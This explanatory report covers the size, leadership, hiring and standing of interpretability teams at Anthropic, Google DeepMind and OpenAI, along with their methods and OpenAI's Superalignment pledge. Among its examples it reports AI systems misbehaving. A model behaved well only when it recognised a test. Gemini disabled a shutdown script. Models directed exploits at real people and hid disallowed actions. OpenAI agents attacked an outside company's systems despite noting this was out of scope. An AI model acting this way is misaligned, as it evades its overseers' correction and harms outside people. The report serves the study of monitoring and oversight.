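# Staffing and Standing of Interpretability Teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

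## What does an interpretability team do, and how can outsiders judge its standing?

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, three of the companies that build the most capable models, each have a team for it. Anthropic's Interpretability team is one of seven groups listed on the company's research pages, alongside others for alignment, economics and stress-testing. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, is one of the company's safety groups. OpenAI's interpretability team is part of its research staff. The company also hosts researchers from Goodfire, a startup that builds interpretability tools, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

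A team's standing is its influence inside its company. The companies publish little about it, so outsiders have to infer it from indirect signs, and they need to know what the work consists of to read those signs correctly.

### Why a trained network is hard to read

Programmers can investigate why an ordinary program misbehaved by reading its source code, which somebody wrote. The developers of a neural network instead design a training process, which adjusts a vast collection of numbers until the network's outputs are good. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described this in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column in 2026 as "sort of growing it." The procedure the network learns is somewhere in the numbers. Developers do not need to understand that procedure and almost never do, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*,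 a review whose authors include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code (quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters, 2026). The task is harder than that because nobody wrote source code for the network in the first place. The network may also use a procedure that no person would choose. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and wrap round, but the network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

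The network's individual neurons are also hard to interpret. Many seem to respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model was active for cats' faces and also for car fronts. The leading explanation, superposition, is that a network with too few neurons for everything it represents packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He argues that the image network behind much of the classic evidence had architectural faults, and that after ordinary improvements 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. He offers this as a working hypothesis, and his employer has a commercial interest in interpretable networks. Outsiders also cannot check whether such findings apply to the big companies' own models, whose architectures are secret, as testingthewaters notes.

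### The basic methods

Anthropic's alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. When Anthropic ran them on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it picked the most ethical action whenever it recognised one (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

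Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. Researchers can tell a model in one prompt that it is being tested and in another that the user is real, then record its activations at the same stage of the computation each time. The difference between the two sets of numbers is a rough approximation of how the model represents "this is a test".

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property. To build one for test recognition, a researcher labels many prompts as tests or real conversations, then fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for the tests and low for the conversations. A high score shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model acts on it, since probes detect correlations rather than causes.

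A researcher building a probe must already know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require this. It is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features, which researchers hope are meaningful. They then read the passages on which a feature is active and guess what it stands for. One feature might respond to prompts that look staged, for example. An SAE does only the first of Sharkey and colleagues' three steps of reverse engineering, which are breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions.

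Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations or subtracting one. If *v* is the difference between the "test" list and the "real user" list, the researcher replaces the activations *a* with *a* − *cv*, where *c* sets the strength. When Anthropic's researchers did this to Sonnet 4.5, its measured misbehaviour rate was roughly 8%. The fix was partial, so 8% is not the model's true rate, but it was much more informative than zero. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda stressed that the method was crude, because the difference came from a single pair of prompts.

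White-box monitoring means checking a model's activations, as well as its written output, for signs of trouble. The probe for test recognition would become a monitor if engineers ran it during every later evaluation. It would flag the runs in which good behaviour deserves less trust.

### What a team produces

Interpretability teams build tools for other researchers. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, and released the code. Their work appeared in the October issue of *Circuits Updates*, a bulletin from Anthropic's team. Teams also explain how models work, as in the account of the network that did clock arithmetic with waves. They build monitors and investigate why a model did a particular thing.

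Anthropic rehearsed investigations of this kind with a game. One group trained a model with a known defect, then gave the model and a sample of its training data to four teams who did not know what the defect was. After the teams had searched freely for a while, Anthropic gave them one of the model's 52 odd behaviours and asked for its root cause. Anthropic's interpretability team has since had real cases to investigate. Jack Lindsey, a researcher on the team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and that the team has invested heavily in finding out why.

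An interpretability team can investigate a model's behavior without examining its internals. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was working through a set of mathematics problems. White-box methods required substantial resources on so large a model, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. The model appeared confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Nanda and colleagues stopped there because the simple method had worked.

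### How it differs from other safety work

It is still useful to distinguish interpretability from its neighbours, though cases like that blur the line. Training methods change what a model is like. At Anthropic, a separate team develops the methods, environments and datasets for training Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, according to the company's *Alignment* page. Behavioural evaluation puts a model into a situation and records what it does. Anthropic automates some of this with Petri and Bloom, two tools that appear on its *Alignment Science Blog*. Sonnet 4.5 exposed the weakness of this approach, which is that a model can pass a test without being safe if it recognises the test.

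A third kind of work is reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This can be very effective. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to solve a coding benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. According to Axios, one of them wrote that "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and then decided to continue. Investigators could find this by reading the agent's reasoning, without using a probe.

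They would need one if the model had not written the thought down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. He thinks this makes white-box monitoring more urgent. He has an interest in saying so, because his team would supply that monitoring, but a colleague who would use it agrees. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that auditing models "is starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as interpretability.

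### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Ambitious interpretability means trying to fully or largely reverse-engineer how a model works. Pragmatic interpretability means trying to solve specific safety problems with whatever method works, and judging the results by measurable tasks. Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved from the ambitious approach to the pragmatic one over the previous year. Anthropic's team has moved partly in the same direction. Its main aim used to be a full understanding of networks' mechanisms, but by December 2026 it gave more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

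Nanda and colleagues base the pragmatic case on how easily researchers fool themselves about whether they are making progress. Their remedy is a proxy task, an objective problem on today's models that stands in for the real goal with future ones. One example is getting Sonnet 4.5 to stop treating its evaluations as tests. The team gives a new direction about two weeks to show promise and abandons it if it doesn't. It concedes that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would score well on a benchmark but fail against strategic deception.

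One reader objected in a comment on the post that the most important breakthroughs cannot be planned this way, and asked what Newton or Darwin would have achieved had they considered only ideas expected to produce results within ten years. Nanda and colleagues grant that this might be right. They report disagreement inside the team over how much curiosity-driven work to do, and they want some of the field to keep doing it. But they argue that such work already attracts more researchers than its value warrants, because researchers enjoy it. Nanda himself has low hopes for the ambitious programme. Introducing a 2025 interview with him, Wiblin reported Nanda's view that its boldest version is "probably dead". That judgement was premature if Cammarata is right that networks are legible as they stand.

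A company can use pragmatic work sooner, so a team that chooses it may gain influence in the same years that it gives up its most ambitious goal.

### Five signs of standing

Headcount is the most obvious sign of a team's standing, but it is easy to misread. It shows roughly how much salaried effort a company gives to the work, but not how much priority the work has, because the company grows too. If a team doubles from 20 people to 40 while its company grows from 500 to 2,000 (the figures are invented), the team's share of staff falls from 4% to 2%. A count also depends on whom it includes. Anthropic's team publishes work by participants in a fellowship programme. Goodfire's researchers at OpenAI will monitor training runs and help with debugging, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but a count of OpenAI's employees would miss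 them. Nor does headcount still correspond to a fixed amount of labour. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. That ratio covers the whole company, and the interpretability team's may be quite different.

Compute, the processing capacity used to train, run and study models, is in some ways a better sign of a team's standing, because the team competes for it with the people who build and sell the products. Studying a frontier model requires running it, and training an SAE on it takes even more compute. But companies seldom publish a team's allocation, and they may not deliver the compute they promise. Low use is also ambiguous, because some useful work, such as the subtraction that rescued the Sonnet 4.5 tests, needs very little compute.

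A team's reporting line, meaning whom its leader answers to, shows who can redirect the team and how many managers a worrying result must pass through before it reaches someone who can act on it. It doesn't show whether that person will listen. Outsiders often have only a company's web pages to go by, and these are a poor guide to reporting lines. Anthropic, for example, presents Interpretability and Alignment side by side, with 35 posts from Interpretability and 50 from Alignment, which indicates how much each team publishes but not how much authority it has.

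Public goals are most useful when outsiders can check them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example from another field. In February 2026, the company committed to building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as the participants in Anthropic's public bug bounty, as judged by a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic declared the goal complete on October 6, though it assessed the result itself. The interpretability team's stated mission, to be able to explain the behaviour of language models, has no deadline, test or notice of completion. A goal with a deadline shows that a company was willing to risk a visible failure, but not that it provided the means to succeed.

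The remaining sign, use in decisions about models, comes closest to what standing means but is the hardest to observe. A company may mention an interpretability result in a system card, the document it publishes with a model to report its tests and risks, without having relied on it. Better evidence would be a release that the company delayed, or a model that it retrained, because of what the team found. The Sonnet 4.5 work changed what Anthropic knew about a model before release, but that doesn't prove it changed the decision. Interest from a company's leaders is also some evidence. The Information (2026) reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup* that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The talks are evidence that OpenAI's leaders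 wanted interpretability, but weaker evidence about the standing of OpenAI's own team, since the leaders looked for it outside the company.

A change of method belongs on none of these lists, though it is easy to mistake for a cut. Google DeepMind's team gave SAEs a lower priority after finding them good at discovering unexpected things but worse than simpler methods at detecting a known concept, and its researchers moved to other problems. Anthropic's team still had uses for SAEs in 2026. In the June issue of *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) call them a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour. They also describe a version that summarises a whole turn of conversation at once, because ordinary SAEs can produce millions of feature activations from a single transcript. Even a team's name is a weak guide. Nanda and colleagues write that their new programme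 is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and that they do not much mind what the company calls the team.

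## How many people work on interpretability at each company?

None of the three companies appears to publish a current headcount for its interpretability team. The closest to an official figure is for Google DeepMind's wider safety group, which had between 30 and 50 people in August 2024. An unsourced estimate of about 50 people circulates for Anthropic's team, and there seems to be no public estimate for OpenAI's. Anthropic's total headcount is much better documented. It grew so fast between 2024 and 2026 that the interpretability team could have grown a lot and still become a smaller share of the company.

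### What the companies have stated

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers belong to its AGI Safety & Alignment team. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes the team as two groups, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. AGI Alignment's subteams include mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight, which works on ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check.

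The figure of 30 to 50 comes from the comments on the Alignment Forum version of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. A reader asked how big AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety were. The person who had calculated the group's growth figures replied that the answer depended on where you drew the boundaries, and that "anywhere between 30 and 50 is defensible". The range excludes people working on the safety of current products and on adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberately crafted attacks).

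The group had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, a combined factor of about 1.9 (1.39 × 1.37). If it had 30 to 50 people in August 2024, it would have had roughly 16 to 26 at the start of 2023, assuming the group's boundaries were drawn the same way throughout. The person who chose the boundaries for the growth figures called them arbitrary but expected other choices to give similar results. The interpretability subteam was only part of the group, so it must have had fewer than 50 people in August 2024, and probably far fewer.

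The estimate for Anthropic is for December 2025 and, according to the web page that gives it, has no published source. It may well be right, but nobody outside can check who counted or whether they included fellows, managers and engineers on loan from other teams. Anthropic calls the team "fast-growing" in a job notice, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, but doesn't give its size. Google DeepMind's range is less precise than the Anthropic estimate but more useful, because someone with inside knowledge gave it on a known date and explained whom it left out.

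OpenAI is no more specific. Its job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Interpretability*, which the recruitment site Refer Me carried in 2026, offers "close collaboration with a highly motivated team" but does not give the team's size. Staff numbers for Superalignment, the alignment group that OpenAI set up in 2023, would not show how many people worked on interpretability, because the group also did other work.

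OpenAI's count could also jump if its talks with Goodfire led to an acquisition. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* also raises the possibility of a partnership, which would leave the count unchanged.

### Estimating size from author lists

Without headcounts, outsiders can count the authors on papers. The usual method would be to choose one major interpretability paper per team per year, count only the authors who list the company as their affiliation, and compare the totals over time. For Anthropic, the obvious candidates are the papers the team recommends to job applicants, such as *Toy Models of Superposition*, *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

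The difficulty is that the answer depends heavily on which document one picks, as four recent publications show.

| Publication | Date | Names from Anthropic | Names from Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues, a review of the field | January 2025 | 3 | 2 |
| *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a team's strategy | December 2025 | none | 8 |
| Der and colleagues, a short research note | June 2026 | 3, under a fellowship heading | none |
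| Lindsey, a team's strategy | December 2026 | 1 | none |

Google DeepMind's team almost certainly did not quadruple within a year, although its author count in the first two rows did. The review drew a few authors from each of many organisations, whereas much of the team may have signed the December post, which set out the team's own plans. Author counts are not comparable even between documents of the same kind. Anthropic's team published its own statement of priorities a year later with a single author, although the team had more than one member. A yearly series built from one flagship paper per team would therefore mostly reflect differences in who gets credit.

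Author lists can overcount a team because companies often credit colleagues from other teams who trained the model or built the computing tools, and visitors may list the company as their affiliation. The byline of the fellowship note by Der and colleagues does not show which of the three authors, if any, were permanent staff. Affiliations also change. Bilal Chughtai appears under Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in the January 2025 review, and then as one of eight authors on Google DeepMind's post that December. Counting names without checking each person's affiliation at the time would put him at the wrong organisation for one of the two.

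The opposite error, missing people who work on the team, is at least as likely. An engineer who keeps the team's software running may not appear on any paper. Nick Turner, for example, edited the fellowship note but is not one of its authors. The team says its bulletin includes minor points it is "unlikely to ever write a paper about". A researcher who spends three months on one of the incident investigations that Lindsey describes may publish nothing from it. An interpretability team that becomes more useful to its company could therefore grow while fewer names appear on its papers.

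A better method than relying on one paper would be to list everyone named in a full year's publications and check where each person worked, though this would still miss people who published nothing. For Google DeepMind, eight is a reasonable minimum for December 2025 if all eight signatories were employees at the time.

### Did Anthropic's team keep pace with the company?

Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 late that year. The company had roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). EconoTimes attributes these figures to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator in October to sell shares to the public.

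The company therefore grew about 5.6-fold between the end of 2024 and the end of September 2026. The interpretability team would have had to grow by the same factor to keep its share of staff. No sourced count of the team exists for either date, so its share on both dates is unknown.

The figure of 50 is unsourced, but it can still show how large the effect might be. It refers to December 2025, and the company's total staff for that month has to be estimated from earlier and later totals. The table shows two ways of estimating the total at the end of the month.

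| Assumption about Anthropic's growth | Estimated staff, end of 2025 | Share for a team of 50 | Team needed by September 30, 2026 to hold that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage each month | about 2,500 | 2.0% | about 105 |
| Same number of people each month | about 3,400 | 1.5% | about 77 |

If the team had grown from 50 to 75 over those nine months, its share of the company would still have fallen on either assumption, since 75 out of 5,300 is 1.4%. If it had stayed at 50, its share would have fallen to 0.9%. Anthropic's description of the team as growing therefore doesn't show whether its share rose or fell.

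A falling share would not necessarily mean that Anthropic valued the work less. EconoTimes reports that the company's revenue rose from $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, a factor of 14. A company growing that fast needs many more people to sell to customers, support them and keep the service running. Comparing with research staff alone would be fairer, but the published totals cover all employees.

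Staff numbers also don't account for compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $3.152 billion on personnel. Much of the compute presumably served customers, but a small team with generous access to the rest could be better resourced than a large team without it.

The same calculation cannot be done for OpenAI because there is no count of its interpretability team. Pasricha gives the company's total staff as 375 in February 2023 and 770 late that year, and Refer Me's copy of the interpretability job advertisement puts it at 5,000 to 10,000. If that range is right, OpenAI grew between 6.5-fold and 13-fold after late 2023. For Google DeepMind, there is neither a team count nor a company total.

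### What hiring and pay reveal

Job advertisements are the most common public evidence about these teams, but it is easy to read too much into them. For example, in a January 2026 copy of its notice, Anthropic said it had no open posts for research managers on the interpretability team but was "actively growing" its number of research engineers and scientists, and it encouraged people interested in individual research to apply for those jobs instead.

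This could mean that the existing managers had room for more staff, or that Anthropic preferred to promote managers from within. It isn't evidence of a hiring freeze. It also doesn't mean that the team lacked direction, because Anthropic pairs each manager with a research lead who does not manage people. The manager helps turn the lead's ideas into goals and handles careers, performance and recruitment. A program that counted Anthropic's interpretability listings would count this notice as a vacancy, although Anthropic was only collecting the names of possible candidates for later openings.

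The wording may also have been out of date. The notice describes research on Claude 3.5 Haiku as the team's most recent work, but by January 2026 that model was well behind Anthropic's latest. Companies reuse such text, so "actively growing" may describe the team as it was some months earlier.

OpenAI listed 886 open jobs on December 4, 2026, including one for a "Researcher, Alignment Interpretability". The listing shows that OpenAI was recruiting for the field then, but not how many people it wanted. One listing can cover several positions; a single entry for sales and partnerships, for example, covers 13 locations. A listing can also be for a replacement, which would not make the team larger. Job titles also don't always show who works on interpretability. The same department was looking for a researcher on how well people can monitor a model's chain of thought, who might use interpretability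 methods without joining an interpretability team. The advertisement on Refer Me names a different department, Safety Systems, so it may not have been for the same job.

Anthropic's pay range for a manager was $340,000 to $425,000 a year, for someone with at least two to five years of management experience. OpenAI's range for a researcher was $310,000 to $460,000, and it asked for two or more years of research engineering experience and either a doctorate or a research background. The midpoints are almost the same, at $382,500 and $385,000, but the jobs are different, so the figures don't show which company pays its interpretability staff better.

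Anthropic's range also covers only base salary, with equity on top. EconoTimes reports that the company attributed a $1.9 billion rise in stock-based pay and a $510 million rise in cash pay to its larger workforce, so an advertised salary may be the smaller part of what a researcher earns. High pay mainly reflects competition for people with these skills. Finding out whether a company especially values interpretability would require comparing these ranges with its offers to similarly senior researchers on other teams.

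Google DeepMind's recruitment material gives more direct evidence of what limited the work. In *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, online by April 2025, the safety group described itself as small relative to Google. It had substantial compute and named people as "by far our biggest resource bottleneck". Recruiters have a reason to write this, since it tells applicants that they will matter. But if it was accurate, the group had more worthwhile work than its staff could do, and extra researchers would have helped more than extra compute. The shortage would count against the group's standing if it arose because Google DeepMind approved too few positions, but not if it arose because the group struggled to find suitable candidates.

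## Who has led the teams, and where have their researchers gone?

Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, leads its interpretability research. Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's team, and Dan Mossing has described himself as the leader of OpenAI's. The latest confirmation of Olah's and Nanda's roles is from June 2026, but Mossing's description was online by December 2025 and may be out of date. At least five interpretability researchers have moved between the three companies since 2021. Four of them went to Anthropic, but the sample is too small to conclude that talent is concentrating there.

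### The group that began at OpenAI

Olah came from Google to OpenAI, where he led an interpretability group. In 2020 the group began publishing the circuits thread, a series of articles on how connected neurons in an image-recognition network detect things such as curves and dogs' heads. Olah then left with colleagues from other parts of OpenAI, and they founded Anthropic in 2021.

The research programme moved to Anthropic with him. In an April 2024 job notice, *Team Manager, Interpretability*, Anthropic described the team's papers as a continuation of work its members had done before they joined, including the circuits thread. Shan Carter, one of those members, co-wrote the thread's opening article at OpenAI and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023.

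But Nick Cammarata, who also co-wrote the opening article, stayed at OpenAI and in 2023 worked on using one language model to explain the neurons of another. He left later, and The Information now calls him "a onetime OpenAI researcher". OpenAI's interpretability work after 2021 therefore partly continued the same programme under different people.

### Anthropic's two kinds of leader

Anthropic has paired technical leads with managers since at least 2024. In a notice that year, it explained that it thought leading a larger team involved four disciplines, too many for one person to sustain. It added that there was more than one successful way to split the work.

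Olah is on the technical side. In June, Fortune (2026) gave his title as interpretability research lead in a report on his appearance at the Vatican beside Pope Leo XIV, who was presenting an encyclical on the dangers of AI. Anthropic's notices do not name anyone who has held the manager's job, so it is unclear whether the team has had one manager since 2021 or several.

Having a founder as leader helps the team's standing, because a founder can take its case directly to the people who run the company, which an ordinary research manager may not be able to do. But some of that influence may be Olah's rather than the team's and would be lost if he left, and a founder who represents the company in public has less time to supervise research.

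Jack Lindsey leads a smaller group called Model Psych, by his own account in *Jack Lindsey*, a MATS profile that was online by May 2026. (MATS is a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors.) The group studies how models represent emotions, personas and their own situation, and it audits Anthropic's production models by looking for signs of deception in their activations. Lindsey's title is only "Member of Technical Staff". MATS gives Mossing the same title at OpenAI, so job titles don't show who leads these teams.

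Lindsey alone wrote the whole team's statement of priorities in December 2026. This suggests that Model Psych's interests had spread, though it doesn't mean that he had replaced Olah, since a company may ask any senior researcher to write such a statement. One of the newer directions he lists for the team is research that describes a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction, which is close to what his own group was already doing.

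### How Nanda came to lead Google DeepMind's team

Nanda learned interpretability while working under Olah at Anthropic, then worked independently before joining Google DeepMind, according to Longterm Wiki's *About Neel Nanda*, which preserves a copy of his home page. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said he had expected to be an individual researcher, but the team's lead stepped down a few months after he arrived and he gradually took over.

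He did not say when this happened, but he was publishing as a Google DeepMind researcher by July 2023, so the change probably came in 2023 or early 2024. He also did not name his predecessor, so it is unclear who started the company's interpretability work on language models. Tom McGrath, who later co-founded Goodfire, helped start interpretability research at DeepMind, but his early work there included a study of the chess program AlphaZero.

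The youth of the field explains the unplanned succession at least as well as indifference at the company about who ran the team. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Nanda, he was 26, with about four years' experience and no doctorate. He said that in a small, fast-growing field a person can become one of the most experienced researchers very quickly. Google DeepMind could not have found many candidates with ten years of relevant work.

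Nanda still led his team in June 2026, according to the MATS profile *Neel Nanda*, which dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to the middle of 2024. His team shifted to a pragmatic approach during 2025, so his view seems to have changed first. This is consistent with the team being free to set its own direction, though pressure from above could also have played a part.

The team's name is a less useful clue. The team was signing its research updates as the Language Model Interpretability team by 2026, but the name is older and may not reflect a reorganisation after the pragmatic turn. It appears in a company blog post of December 19, 2025, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Gemma Scope 2*. Arthur Conmy, one of the team's researchers, also used it on his website, where the latest papers listed are from 2023. This suggests the name was in use by around then, though Conmy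 may have updated his job description without updating the list. Nanda's MATS profile uses "mechanistic interpretability team", and the two names seem to refer to the same people.

### OpenAI's less settled leadership

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment group until both left the company in May 2024. It is less clear who led the interpretability work under them. William Saunders managed four people studying the internals of language models, and he resigned in February 2024. The review by Sharkey and colleagues lists him in January 2025 at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Jeff Wu was the last-named author of OpenAI's June 2024 paper on training large SAEs. That place often goes to a project's senior researcher, but it doesn't prove that Wu ran the team. Wu also left OpenAI and joined Anthropic.

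"I lead the interpretability team at OpenAI," Mossing writes in his MATS profile, *Dan Mossing*. The profile is undated, so it shows that he led the team at some point before the end of 2025, but not that he still led it a year later.

OpenAI was able to rebuild the team partly from within. Mossing, a former neuroscientist, had worked with Wu, Saunders and Cammarata on the 2023 neuron research. Tom Dupré la Tour, who co-wrote the 2024 SAE paper, was still an interpretability researcher at the company in June 2026, when MATS listed him as a mentor. But at least three people who had done or managed this work under Superalignment left, while Anthropic's team has included the same founder from the start.

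Mossing says he is most interested in simple, practical methods for making models safer, and Nanda would probably describe his own preference similarly. If Mossing was still in his post in 2026, the leaders at both Google DeepMind and OpenAI favoured practical methods before Anthropic's team announced its own change of priorities.

### Is talent concentrating at Anthropic?

The table lists the known moves between the three companies by people who had worked on interpretability at the company they left. Nanda worked independently between his two jobs, and Carter may also have spent time elsewhere.

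| Researcher | From | To | When | Work after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | OpenAI | Anthropic | 2021 | Interpretability |
| Shan Carter | OpenAI | Anthropic | By October 2023 | Interpretability |
| Neel Nanda | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | By July 2023 | Interpretability |
| Jeff Wu | OpenAI | Anthropic | By January 2025 | Not clear |
| Arthur Conmy | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | June 2026 | Alignment training |

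Anthropic gained four people and lost one, Google DeepMind gained one and lost one, and OpenAI gained none and lost three. These moves seem to support the idea that the field's talent is concentrating at Anthropic.

Five moves are too few to support that conclusion. If each had been equally likely to go into Anthropic or out of it, at least four of the five would still have gone in about 19% of the time (6 chances in 32). Olah arguably should not count, because he was helping to found Anthropic and could not have moved in the other direction. Without him, three of the four moves went in, and at least that many would go in by chance 31% of the time.

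Anthropic's fast growth also makes equal odds the wrong comparison. It had far more jobs to fill than people who could leave, so it would probably have gained more people than it lost even if researchers had no special preference for it.

The two most recent arrivals are also weak evidence because neither clearly joined Anthropic's interpretability team. Conmy left an interpretability team to work on training models to behave well, so he added to Anthropic's staff but not to its interpretability team. The journal version of the review by Sharkey and colleagues, published in September 2025, lists Wu as one of three authors at Anthropic, with the note "Work done prior to joining Anthropic", but does not give his team. The only two people in the table who clearly went to Anthropic to do interpretability, Olah and Carter, had both arrived by 2023.

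Some researchers left the big companies altogether. McGrath left Google DeepMind for Goodfire, which he founded with Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, and Cammarata joined it after working at OpenAI. The Information describes Goodfire as "Anthropic-backed", so Anthropic has a financial interest in a company that employs former staff of both its rivals. But in November 2026 OpenAI gave Goodfire's researchers access to its systems. If OpenAI had bought the startup, Cammarata would have counted as returning to OpenAI, even though he might have stayed in the same job.

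The three companies also hire researchers from elsewhere. Aryaman Arora, an interpretability researcher from Stanford University, went to Anthropic in 2026, and Bilal Chughtai went from Apollo Research to Google DeepMind's team in 2025. Neither appears in the table. New entrants may well outnumber the people who switch companies. The table lists five moves, while seven of the about 50 people Nanda had mentored by July 2025 were doing important work at leading AI companies, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours.

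Conmy's departure also coincided with others unrelated to interpretability. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* that Noam Shazeer had left for OpenAI a day earlier. Conmy may have had reasons specific to his field, but his move could equally be part of a wider competition for Google DeepMind's researchers.

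To test properly whether interpretability researchers are concentrating at Anthropic, one would compare the company's share of them at two dates. Wiblin said in 2025 that hundreds of people were contributing to the field, but nobody appears to have published a count by employer. Without one, a handful of moves could easily suggest a different trend from the change in Anthropic's overall share.

### Why the known moves are a biased sample

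Most moves that become public are by well-known people. Less prominent staff can change employers without outsiders noticing, so Anthropic's team could have lost several of them even though the table shows only gains.

People also announce some moves more readily than others. Someone who joins a famous company has good reason to say so, and someone who starts a company must, because investors and recruits need to hear about it. A researcher who leaves for family reasons or transfers to a product team within the company has much less reason to post about it. Internal transfers are nearly invisible from outside, but they matter a good deal for a team's standing because they show what the company wants its interpretability researchers to do instead.

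Websites and papers can still list a researcher's old employer after a move. The version of Conmy's website whose newest listed papers date from 2023 placed him at Google DeepMind, which was no longer correct after June 2026. Journal publication adds further delay. The September 2025 version of Sharkey and colleagues' review still listed Chughtai at Apollo Research, but it may have kept his affiliation from January, so we can't tell from it when in 2025 he moved.

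Paper authorship doesn't reliably show who has stayed or left. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had eight authors, and all except Lewis Smith were also authors of a paper from Google DeepMind's team in June 2026. Conmy was one of those seven, and he left that month. Smith's absence may mean only that he was working on something else.

These biases probably make Anthropic's gains look larger than they are, because it was the fastest-growing and most closely watched destination of the period, but this is a guess. The companies could settle the matter by publishing how many interpretability researchers joined and left each year, but none appears to do so.

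## What happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team and its compute pledge?

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, and disbanded it in May 2024, days after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. When it announced the team, the company pledged a fifth of the compute it held at the time to the team's work. People familiar with the team said it never received anything close to that. Some of the team's interpretability researchers also left, but others stayed, and interpretability research at OpenAI continued.

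### What OpenAI announced

Superalignment was OpenAI's name for getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that such systems could arrive within the decade and could cause human extinction. The company's existing methods relied on people judging a model's output, but people could not reliably judge the output of a system much smarter than themselves.

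OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. The team would train this automated researcher with help from other AI systems that assessed its output, then search it for problems. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

The Superalignment team planned to search models for bad behaviour and for "problematic internals". It would look for the latter using automated interpretability, in which AI systems help to explain the parts of a network, because a large model has far too many parts for people to go through by hand. OpenAI's researchers had already tried the idea in their 2023 work on explaining neurons.

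Interpretability was one of several checks. OpenAI did not announce how it would divide the compute among them, so even full delivery of the pledge would not have guaranteed the interpretability researchers any compute.

OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical challenges, and admitted that it might fail. A solution had to include evidence and arguments that convinced machine learning and safety researchers.

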